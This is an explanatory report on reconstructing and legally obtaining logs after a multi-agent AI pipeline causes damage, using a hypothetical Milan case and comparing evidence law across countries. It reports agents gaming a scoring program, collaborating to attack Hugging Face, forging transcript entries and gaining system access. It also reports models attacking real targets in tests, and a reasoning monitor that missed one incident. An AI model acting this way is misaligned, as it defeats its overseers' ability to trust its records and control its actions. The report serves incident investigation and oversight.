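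OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, uses the same kind of identifier. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to events such as calling an agent or running a tool, and to details such as the agent's identifier and its model. At the end of 2025 the project still classed these conventions as in development, so names could change between versions. By default the conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies because it may contain personal or confidential data, so a firm that follows them may have no copy of the instruction that led to the damage.

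#### Verifiable identity

An agent can prove its identity with a cryptographic key and a certificate that ties the key to a firm. At each handoff, the agent proves that it holds the key without revealing the key itself. The other firm then knows whose key it is, but not which model or instructions the agent is using, or whether someone has stolen the key.

In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research into agent security and identity. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how companies could identify agents, control what they may do and link each action to whoever authorised it. The initiative aims for voluntary standards, so a firm can ignore them without breaking any rule.

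#### Signatures

A firm can use the same key to sign each message its agent sends. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved those exact words and that nobody has changed them since. If the Singapore firm signs a list of orders to cancel, it can't credibly claim later that it sent a different list.

But a signed record proves only that its author made a statement, not that the statement is true. If a tool returns a signed message saying it deleted a file, the investigator still has to check the file store. The receiver should also sign a receipt, because otherwise the sender can prove what it wrote but not that the message arrived. Signatures don't settle what a message meant, either. In the Australian report's coffee example, both firms could have signed the number 18 and still disagreed about whether it meant bags or crates.

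#### Tamper-evident logs

A firm could still delete or rewrite entries in its own log before an investigator sees it. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by linking each entry to the one before. The software computes a short fingerprint of each entry together with the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it.

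A firm that controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so it needs to give a recent one to an outsider, such as its customer or a public register. The outsider can then detect later changes to anything logged up to that point. The method doesn't protect against entries that were false from the start or events the firm never logged.

### What records established in the Hugging Face attack

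In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit weaknesses in software. Hundreds of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research.

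OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning of one agent, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Many had accidentally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

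Using these records, the researchers could trace messages back to the actions that produced them and work out which agents had delegated what to whom. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that began with this coordinator, often through other agents. The researchers could also tell that about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

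To check how complete the evidence was, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action behind each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Hugging Face provided a check from outside OpenAI. It reported that it had cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts supported that date.

The gaps in the evidence are just as relevant to the Milan case. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. None had times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them, and they tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name for itself. A verified identity in each log entry would have prevented that mistake.

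More seriously, at least 96 transcripts contained false entries. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, and some of them found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A tamper-evident log would have preserved these false entries. To catch them, an investigator needs a record from a system that the agent can't alter.

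OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By the day before, agents had gained enough access to its systems that they could probably have edited or deleted messages, though METR thought it unlikely that they had done so to any important extent. A copy from a week earlier would have removed most of the doubt, which is a good reason to copy the logs on the day the harm comes to light.

This was a favourable case for an investigator, because one company held nearly all the records and invited outsiders in. The Decoder reported that METR had been urging AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent researchers. OpenAI still set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. The investigation still used about $400,000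 of computing credits. The Milan company's losses would justify only a much smaller investigation, and seven firms would have to agree to it.

### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the log may contain it. An investigator should read it, because it can point to the document or instruction the model was working from. But this reasoning is also model output, and it may omit or misstate what produced the action.

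Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July 2026, Anthropic said of the first three incidents that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it regularly wrote in its reasoning. In September, the company corrected itself, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of that reasoning.

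It changed its mind partly because of a series of experiments. Researchers restarted a model from chosen points in a transcript, edited the evidence in front of it, and checked whether it acted differently. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation had no meaningful effect on its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weaker evidence should have made more difference. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead significantly less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

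Anthropic also tested a monitoring system that reads models' reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Based on the model's reasoning, the monitor had wrongly classified the environment as simulated. An investigator who relies on the same text could make the same mistake.

Rerunning a step with one thing changed is better evidence of cause than the model's explanation, but it needs the same model, the same instructions and the full input. It also takes many runs, because a model can respond differently each time. With a hosted model, these reruns depend on the developer. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. With an open-weight model, an independent expert can rerun the disputed step years later without help from the Chinese developer, as long as the Singapore firm has kept the input,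 the settings and its copy of the model.

### Finding the responsible agent in a complete log

Even if all the firms hand over complete and accurate logs, someone still has to find the mistake in them. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues compiled Who&When, a dataset of logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest step that, if done correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then tested three ways for language models to find the same agent and step: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, and repeatedly narrowing the search to one half of the log.

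The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, but no method named the exact step in more than 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for finding the step.

Later methods improved on this. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), Alva West and colleagues had a model infer the hidden causes of a failure, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This found the right step in 47 per cent of the logs from automatically assembled systems, compared with about 17 per cent for the simpler methods, and in 29 per cent of those from hand-built systems, compared with about 12 per cent. The newest models may well do better, since both studies used models that are now more than a year old.

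The evidence from 2026 comes from real investigations, not a benchmark, so it has no comparable score. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. One of these AI analysts missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under an innocent-looking description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have covered the same material in six days without AI.

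Anthropic had a similar experience when its first search for incidents, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out a group of tests that also had internet access. It discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found an incident from January among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. AI can search far more material than people can, but a person has to check that the search covers the right logs and read the decisive entries.

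A correct answer on Who&When also doesn't establish who is legally at fault. The dataset labels one step per failure, but in a real pipeline one agent may make the first mistake and another may fail to catch it. Legal responsibility depends on what each firm should have done, which a log can't show.

### What the Milan company can establish

The Milan company and the Irish firm copy and combine their logs on the first day. The orchestrator correctly passed Singapore the instruction to cancel duplicate orders and delete files that customers had marked for removal. The list that came back included genuine orders and files that customers still wanted. The orchestrator carried out the whole list without checking it against the order system or asking a person to approve it.

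The two logs therefore show where the bad list entered the main agent's work, but not why it was bad. Either the specialist agent misjudged good data, or the Indian tool gave it bad data. The Singapore firm's log should contain the tool's reply, and the Indian firm's log could confirm it. The Singapore firm helped stop the agent, but it won't release its log without a legal order, and its system deletes entries after 30 days.

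## Compelling logs from firms in other countries

The Milan company has 30 days to get a legal order for the Singapore firm's log. Police and prosecutors have the strongest powers to get the records, but only if someone may have committed a crime. Regulators can demand information to check whether a firm has followed their rules, but they rarely pass it on to the people who lost money. Private victims have to persuade a court to order disclosure, often in a country where they have never done business.

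Getting a log often takes two orders. A preservation order makes a firm keep data it would otherwise delete, and a production order makes it hand the data over. A preservation order is usually easier to obtain because nobody outside the firm sees the data at that stage.

### Police and prosecutors

More than half of all criminal investigations include a request for electronic evidence held in another country, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2025). But an accident caused by an agent may never lead to a criminal investigation. Under Italian law, damaging someone else's data is a crime only if it is intentional. A prosecutor in Milan would therefore need a reason to suspect more than a mistake, for example that someone built the Indian tool to steal data or that an intruder took over the specialist agent.

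#### American warrants for data stored abroad

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, arguing that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, but Congress ended it in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. The act requires companies under American jurisdiction that provide communications, storage or processing services to the public to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the server is in another country.

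Who controls a record therefore matters more than where it is stored. If the US developer in the Milan case ran its model in a German data centre, an American warrant could still reach the text. The warrant would not reach the Singapore firm's log in Malaysia, because no American company controls it. Investigators can also ask an American provider in writing to preserve records, without going to a judge first. The provider must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if investigators renew the request.

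Foreign prosecutors have a harder time because the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law from 1986, generally forbids these providers to give the content of users' communications to a foreign government. The CLOUD Act allows exceptions for countries that have an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The EU was still negotiating one in June 2026, according to *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026).

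#### The EU's production and preservation orders

The European Parliament and Council's *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, lets a judge or prosecutor in one EU country send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. It has applied since 18 August 2026 and covers providers that offer services in the EU, wherever they keep the data.

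The Regulation sorts data by how much it reveals, and an agent's log would probably contain all the main types. An account holder's name and billing details are subscriber data, which a prosecutor can order for any offence. The times of the agent's calls and the systems it contacted are traffic data, while its instructions and replies are content. To order traffic data or content, the prosecutor needs a judge's approval, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes attacks on information systems.

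The provider must secure the data as soon as a production order arrives and normally has ten days to hand it over. If the order is for traffic data or content, the authorities in the provider's country usually receive a copy and have the same ten days to object, for example because the data is legally privileged. In an emergency the provider has eight hours. The Regulation limits emergencies to imminent threats to people's lives or safety, including threats from damage to critical infrastructure, so cancelled orders and deleted files wouldn't qualify.

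Prosecutors can order a provider to preserve data for any offence. The provider must keep the data for 60 days, and prosecutors can extend this by 30. If they confirm within that time that they have requested production, the provider must keep the data until the request is completed, even if it goes through a slower procedure between governments. Member states must be able to fine a provider up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for disobeying a preservation or production order.

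These orders cover only data the provider holds when the order arrives, so they can't recover deleted logs or make the provider start logging. They also don't require the provider to decrypt anything.

Production orders must also normally go to the data's controller rather than its processor. Under EU data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the Milan case, the controller is probably the Milan company, with the Irish firm as its processor. A prosecutor could send the order directly to the Irish firm if contacting the Milan company might harm the investigation, for instance because the company was a suspect.

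#### Whether the Regulation covers models and agents

The Regulation covers communications services, internet address services, and other online services that let users communicate with each other or that store or process data for them. Storing or processing data brings a service under the Regulation only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. This definition was written before AI agents were common, and it fits them badly.

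Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the covered services but says that the definition is unclear and that each service needs its own assessment. Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* adds that data processing is not enough if it is only ancillary. A chatbot that saves its users' conversations fits the definition fairly well. A model service that returns text to another company's software and keeps a copy for 30 days only to check for abuse fits much less well, because customers aren't paying for storage.

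The other condition is a substantial connection to the EU. An office there is enough, and so is a significant number of users in a member state or an effort to attract them. A website that people in the EU can merely open doesn't count. Applied to the Milan case, the two conditions give roughly this result:

| Firm | Is the service covered? | Is there a sufficient link to the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Irish system provider | Probably, if saved files or task histories are an essential part of its product | Yes |
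| US model developer | Doubtful for the model service, likely for a chatbot with saved conversations | Probably, through its European customers |
| Singapore system provider | Doubtful, for the same reason as the model service | Doubtful, if the Irish firm is its only European customer |
| Malaysian compute provider | Yes, as a cloud service | No, for the machines it rents to a Singapore customer |
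| Indian tooling provider | Depends on whether the tool stores users' data | Unclear |

The orders could not compel the Malaysian firm to hand over these records even if it had many European customers, because the orders cover only data from services offered in the EU. Payment tools have a separate exemption. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) explains that a subsidiary providing only financial services falls outside the Regulation, although national production orders can still reach it.

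According to Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package*, the duties fall on individual legal entities, not on the corporate group. An investigator who knows only the brand name on an agent may therefore address an order to the wrong company.

#### Gaps in national implementation

Prosecutors need an appointed recipient for each order. A companion directive gave member states until 18 February 2026 to pass laws for appointing one. Most missed the deadline, and the Commission sent formal notices to 22 of them on 27 March, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026).

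By August, eleven states had adopted laws, six had published drafts and ten had published nothing, according to Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching*. The eleven include Denmark, which the Regulation doesn't bind, so only ten of the 26 participating states had adopted laws, Ireland and Italy among them. Ireland matters more than its size suggests because many of the large technology firms have their European offices there. Its new enforcing authority is the Director of Criminal Justice International Cooperation, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*.

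Lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors can send an order to a provider that has been unable to appoint a recipient because its country has not yet passed the necessary law. European Commission staff said they can't, in informal guidance described by Conventus Law. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) warns that prosecutors may try anyway, and that a Dutch provider might commit an offence by refusing. But if the provider complied, the disclosure might look voluntary and breach data protection law. The staff's reading fits the regulation's text better, because it requires an appointed recipient, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

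The secure computer system for sending orders wasn't operational in August either, according to Houthoff. The Regulation allows other means if the system is down or the files are too large, and an agent's logs could easily be too large. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) reported on 25 September that European authorities had begun issuing requests anyway.

#### Requests between governments

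For records outside these systems, prosecutors use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence under its own law. The request usually goes from the prosecutor to a central authority at home, then to its counterpart abroad, then to a local prosecutor or court. When the Commission proposed the e-Evidence rules, it said this process took ten months on average, compared with up to 120 days for the older procedure between EU countries. The foreign authorities may also refuse if the conduct isn't a crime under their law, and an agent's mistake may not be a crime in either country.

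The UN Convention against Cybercrime would give many more countries a common basis for such requests. It covers electronic evidence for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and includes requests to preserve that evidence urgently. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and at the end of 2025 it had far fewer ratifications than that. Even in force, it would work through governments and would not help a company with a purely civil claim.

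### What regulators can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline in its request. A provider that supplies false or incomplete information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

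Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. An expert with such access could help reconstruct what happened by rerunning a disputed step, if the model and the input still existed.

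But Articles 91 and 92 are for supervising model providers, not for settling a customer's loss. The US developer's documents might show how it tested its model for errors in long tasks, but they wouldn't contain the specialist agent's list of orders. The Irish and Singapore firms build agents on other companies' models, so they ordinarily aren't model providers under these articles. Article 78 also places the Commission under a duty of confidentiality, which protects trade secrets, so victims can't count on seeing what it obtains.

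Data protection authorities have powers that fit the Milan case more closely. Under Article 58(1) of the GDPR, they can order any controller or processor to provide the information they need, and can obtain access to personal data and premises. Italy's Garante could demand the Milan company's records of the 300 customers' files and ask its Irish counterpart for help with the Irish firm. The Irish authority would have to respond within a month. The Singapore firm may not be subject to the GDPR at all, and the Garante has no equivalent right to help from Singapore's regulator.

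Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the customers themselves to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month and free of charge. That copy might include the log entries that mention their accounts, but it wouldn't normally include the agent's plan or the records of what it did to other people's files.

### What private victims can obtain

#### Discovery in American courts

American civil procedure gives a claimant unusually wide access to the other side's records. In discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange evidence, each party can demand relevant documents in the other's possession, custody or control, wherever they are. The other party normally has 30 days to respond. A party can also serve a subpoena on a company outside the case. If a party carelessly loses relevant electronic records after it should have expected a lawsuit, the judge can order measures to remedy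 the harm to the other side. If it destroyed them deliberately, the judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to that party.

The New York Times, other news organisations and authors are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, and they want ChatGPT's logs to see how it reproduces their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September, but the dispute over handing logs to the plaintiffs continued.

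Wang's order in *In re OpenAI* (2025) concerned 20 million "retained, anonymized consumer ChatGPT output logs". According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size but then wanted to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. OpenAI argued that 99.99 per cent of the logs were irrelevant and that producing them would risk exposing confidential information. Wang noted that OpenAI kept tens of billions of consumer logs, and that the sample was relevant to damages and to OpenAI's fair use defence. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reported that she also relied on several protections, including the removal of identifying details and a rule that only the lawyers could see the logs.

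OpenAI objected to the order on 24 November, and again when Wang extended it to the plaintiffs in a parallel class action (OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law*, 2025). On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

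The January ruling is strong evidence that users' privacy alone won't keep an AI company's logs out of an American court, but weaker evidence that the same would hold in a case about an agent. The publishers had at first also asked for logs from business customers and from the API, but the 20 million logs came only from consumers. An agent's requests normally arrive through an API, often under a contract with a confidentiality clause. The publishers also wanted a large anonymous sample, whereas an accident investigator needs the complete log of one identified account.

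By the end of 2025, the publishers had been seeking output logs for more than a year, even though the company holding them was already a party to the case in its own country. A preservation order was in place for part of that time, and without it much of the data might have been lost.

#### American evidence for a foreign case

Under Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code, anyone with an interest in a foreign case, such as the victim, can ask a US federal court for evidence from a person or company in its district. The Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the foreign case need not have started, as long as the applicant reasonably contemplates it. The judge can refuse the request, and considers whether the foreign court would welcome the help, whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign rules on evidence, and how heavy the burden would be.

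The Milan company could use section 1782 to ask for the US developer's copy of the text that passed through its model. But if the developer falls under the Stored Communications Act, an ordinary civil subpoena can't make it reveal the content of its customers' stored communications. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the Act covers a model service, since Congress passed it in 1986 with email and remote computing in mind. The Act allows disclosure with the right person's consent, so the practical answer is for the Irish firm, as the developer's customer, to request the copy or agree to its release.

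#### Requests through foreign courts

Outside the United States, victims usually have to describe the document they want quite precisely. An Italian judge can order a party or a third party to produce a specific document that is necessary to the case, but won't let a claimant search through a company's files. EU law on defective products adds a right to disclosure, but only for claims under that law.

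If the document is abroad, the Italian court can send a request to a foreign court. Between EU countries, Regulation 2020/1783 sets a 90-day limit for carrying it out. Requests to many other countries can go through central authorities under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, but the convention sets no deadline and they often take many months. Italy, Singapore, India, China, Brazil and the United States are parties, but Malaysia is not. A court that wants the Malaysian host's records would have to use diplomatic channels or persuade someone to apply in Malaysia.

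Article 23 of the Convention allows a country to refuse requests for common law pre-trial discovery of documents, and many countries have said that they will. The refusal is aimed at broad American requests for everything relevant to a dispute. A country is much less likely to refuse a request for "the log of task 4471 between 09:00 and 17:00 on 3 March" on this ground, so the task number that the Irish and Singapore firms share is useful for legal requests as well as for engineering.

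Applying directly to the court where the record-holder is based is often faster. Singapore's Rules of Court allow a judge to order a firm to produce documents before a lawsuit begins, or when the firm isn't a party to the lawsuit, to identify possible defendants or for another lawful purpose. English courts can make similar orders. The applicant has to hire local lawyers and will probably have to show a real link to the country. In Singapore, a possible claim against the firm holding the records would provide that link.

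### Laws that forbid handing data over

A firm that receives a valid order may be forbidden to comply by a law in its home country. Lawyers call such a law a blocking statute if it bars firms from giving data to a foreign court or authority without permission. The US Stored Communications Act can likewise prevent firms from complying with European prosecutors' orders, and Conventus Law expects US disclosure restrictions to be the most common conflict under the e-Evidence Regulation.

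The Regulation has a procedure for such conflicts. The provider must object within ten days and explain which foreign law applies and what it forbids. It can't object only because the data is in another country. If the prosecutor still wants the data, a court in the prosecutor's country must weigh the foreign state's interests, the links between the case and each country, the seriousness of the offence and the penalties the provider might face. The provider must preserve the data in the meantime, but the court has no fixed deadline for its decision.

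Article 48 of the GDPR restricts transfers in the other direction. A foreign judgment or official order requiring a firm to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. If a Brazilian court ordered the Irish firm to produce its log, the order alone would not be enough. But Article 48 still allows transfers on other lawful grounds, and Article 49 permits some that are necessary for legal claims. The Irish firm could often solve the problem by removing customers' names, since a log of cancelled orders is useful even with very little personal data.

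China's rule is stricter. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in the country to a foreign court or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The rule covers more than personal data, so a firm can't avoid it by removing names. A firm that breaks it risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the firm can lose its business licence.

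Article 36 hardly matters in the Milan case, because the Chinese developer has no record of the task. The Singapore firm ran its own copy of the model in Malaysia. If it had used the developer's hosted service in China, part of the log would be there, and no foreign court could count on seeing it. An open-weight model is harder to withdraw than a hosted one, but the evidence can be easier for courts to obtain. In either case, the developer's training and safety records would remain in China, and a claimant would need them to prove a defect in the model.

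American courts can order a firm to produce evidence even when a foreign blocking statute forbids it. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), two French state-owned aircraft makers argued that American claimants had to use the Hague Convention, partly because French law made it a crime to hand over evidence in any other way. The Supreme Court held that the Convention was optional and that a blocking statute did not remove an American court's power to order production, though judges should consider the foreign country's interests. A firm can therefore face a penalty in one country for obeying and in another for refusing, and it is more likely to obey the country where it has more to lose.

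### Six legal systems compared

The table below compares the main powers over a log. Where the law sets no deadline, the times are rough estimates, and contested cases take longer.

| System | Main legal powers | Practical reach | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Criminal warrants under the CLOUD Act, civil discovery, section 1782 for foreign cases | Very wide, because many leading model developers and cloud firms are American | 30 days to answer a civil request, but over a year in a hard dispute |
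| European Union | e-Evidence orders, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, data protection powers | Providers with a real link to the EU, but weak for private victims | 10 days or 8 hours for prosecutors, 90 days between civil courts |
| United Kingdom | Production orders at home and, under the US agreement, to American providers; civil orders against outsiders | Good for serious crime that involves American firms, otherwise mainly firms with a British presence | Normally 7 days to answer an overseas production order, weeks or months in civil cases |
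| China | Police and security agencies can demand data from firms in China | Strong at home, but foreign courts need state approval | No fixed limit for approval; a foreign request can take a year or more |
| Singapore | Police production orders, civil production before a lawsuit begins | Firms in Singapore and records they control | Days for urgent preservation, weeks or months for production |
| India | Police and court production orders, demands from the national cybersecurity agency | Firms in India, with foreign firms mostly through government requests | Weeks at home, many months for a foreign request |

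India's log-retention rule gives it an advantage that doesn't depend on the speed of its courts. Since 2022, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required companies to keep their system logs for 180 days. If the Indian tooling provider follows the rule, its logs will outlast the Singapore firm's by five months.

The American advantage comes as much from where the industry is located as from the law. An order under any of these systems works best against a firm with an office, customers or money in the country, and more AI firms would mind losing the American market than the Indian or Singapore one. For the specialist agent's log, though, the Singapore court is the better choice, because the firm that controls the log is in Singapore.

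### The odds and deadlines in the Milan case

Two simple sums show why the Milan company shouldn't plan to collect every record. Both use invented figures and are only illustrative.

When the damage came to light, five other firms held a log segment: the Irish, American, Singapore, Malaysian and Indian firms. Suppose that the Milan company had an 80 per cent chance of obtaining each segment, and that success with one firm did not affect the chances with another. The chance of obtaining all five was then:

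0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So the chance of a complete record was only one in three, even though each request was likely to succeed. With a 95 per cent chance for each segment, it would rise to 77 per cent. Both figures treat the requests as independent. If an urgent application succeeds against one firm, the others may hand over their logs without contesting the request, which makes a complete record more likely than calculated here.

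The Milan company doesn't need all five, however. It already has the Irish log, and either the Singapore log or the Indian one should show what the tool returned. On the same assumptions, the chance of obtaining at least one of them is:

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96

Looking for two copies of the decisive record is therefore a much better plan than trying to complete the set.

The second calculation compares the time each order takes with the 30 days the Singapore firm's system keeps the log before deleting it. The times start on the day of the damage and include a week to find lawyers and prepare.

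| Route to the Singapore log | Day the order takes effect | Margin before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent preservation order from a Singapore court | 12 | 18 days to spare |
| Production order from a Singapore court, without earlier preservation | 60 | 30 days too late |
| Hague request from an Italian court | 180 | 150 days too late |
| Mutual legal assistance, if there is a crime | 300 | 270 days too late |

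Only the preservation order arrives before the logs are deleted. If the Milan company had noticed the damage three weeks later, even that order would have come three days too late. The Indian firm keeps its logs for 180 days, so a local production order on day 60 would arrive four months before they were deleted.

On the first day, the Milan company sends the Singapore firm a letter asking it to suspend deletion. The letter has no legal force of its own, but it will make a later deletion look suspicious. A Singapore judge orders the firm to preserve the log on day 12 and to hand it over on day 70. By then the US developer has deleted its copy of the orchestrator's text, but this does no harm because the Irish firm kept its own copy.

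According to the log, the Indian tool returned correct data, but the specialist agent treated repeat orders as duplicates and files that customers hadn't opened for a long time as marked for removal. The firm that supplied the log had the strongest reason to blame the tool, yet the log shows that its own agent was at fault, so the Milan company accepts it without seeking the Indian copy. The company never asks the Malaysian host for anything.

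## Finding a court, a governing law and an enforceable judgment

The Singapore firm's log shows that its agent made the mistake. To recover any money, the Brazilian supplier and the 300 customers also need a court with power over the firm they are suing and a law that makes that firm liable to them. The judgment must then be enforceable in a country where the firm has assets, because otherwise they could win the case and collect nothing.

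Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability regimes confined to national territory are increasingly inadequate for AI. One of Tran's examples is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He would have faced arguments about which court should hear the case and which law applied before anyone addressed the false statement. But he never pursued the claim, so no court refused to hear it. Existing rules usually do settle which court and which law apply, though the result can differ for each firm in a pipeline.

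### Which court has power over the firm

#### The European Union

The main EU rules are in Regulation 1215/2012 (Brussels I Recast). A claimant can normally sue a firm in the EU country where it is based. Under Article 7(2), the claimant in a tort case, which concerns a wrong that doesn't depend on a contract, can also sue in the place where the harmful event occurred. Since 1976 the EU's Court of Justice has allowed the claimant to choose between the place of the damage and the place of the event that caused it. If a firm in Ireland gave its agent faulty instructions and the agent deleted files in Italy, the victims could sue in either country.

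Most of these rules apply only to defendants based in the EU. For other defendants, each member state uses its own law, with exceptions for matters such as consumer and employment contracts. The European Commission's *On the application of Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2025) points out that access to justice therefore varies, because some countries accept claims that have very little connection to them and others accept far fewer. Article 8 lets a claimant sue several connected defendants in the home court of one of them, but it doesn't cover defendants from outside the EU. The Commission was mainly worried about victims who have to sue a European parent company and its foreign subsidiary separately and may get contradictory judgments. A claimant suing EU and non-EU firms in an agent's pipeline faces the same risk.

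Italy is one of the countries that give their courts broader jurisdiction over firms from outside the EU. Its 1995 statute on private international law extends the rules on harmful events and connected defendants to those firms. A court in Milan can therefore hear a claim against the Singapore firm, although Brussels I Recast doesn't give the court that power.

The EU may eventually adopt common rules for foreign defendants. The most ambitious option in the European Commission's *Review of EU rules on jurisdiction* (2026) includes them, and the Commission plans to make a proposal in the last quarter of 2027. The public consultation ended on 24 November, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU call on cross-border civil judgments* (2026). Most member states had earlier told the Commission that they didn't see the lack of common rules as a problem, so this option may well fail.

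#### The United States

An American court can hear any claim against a company in the state where it is incorporated or headquartered. Lawyers call this general jurisdiction. Elsewhere, a court needs specific jurisdiction, which depends on the link between the claim and the company's activities in the state where the court sits. In California and other western states, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applies a three-part test. The defendant must have deliberately directed its activities at the state or taken advantage of doing business there, the claim must arise from or relate to those activities, and it must be reasonable to make the defendant answer there.

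The Ninth Circuit's *Briskin v. Shopify, Inc.* (2025) made this test easier to meet for online services. Brandon Briskin bought sportswear on his phone in California and sued Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the sale, for secretly installing tracking software. Shopify admitted it could tell the phone was in California. The court found that this admission and the allegation that Shopify had sold profiles based on the data were enough to meet the test. It overruled earlier decisions that required a company to have singled out the state.

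In *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OU* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applied *Briskin* to an Estonian firm that sells software for trading cryptocurrency. Customers sued the firm in California over a data breach, and the judges voted two to one to let the case go ahead. They relied on the firm's privacy policy, which had a section on Californian rights, and on its ability to see users' IP addresses. They also relied on its contract with Cloudflare, a Californian company, which placed disputes under Californian law and in Californian courts.

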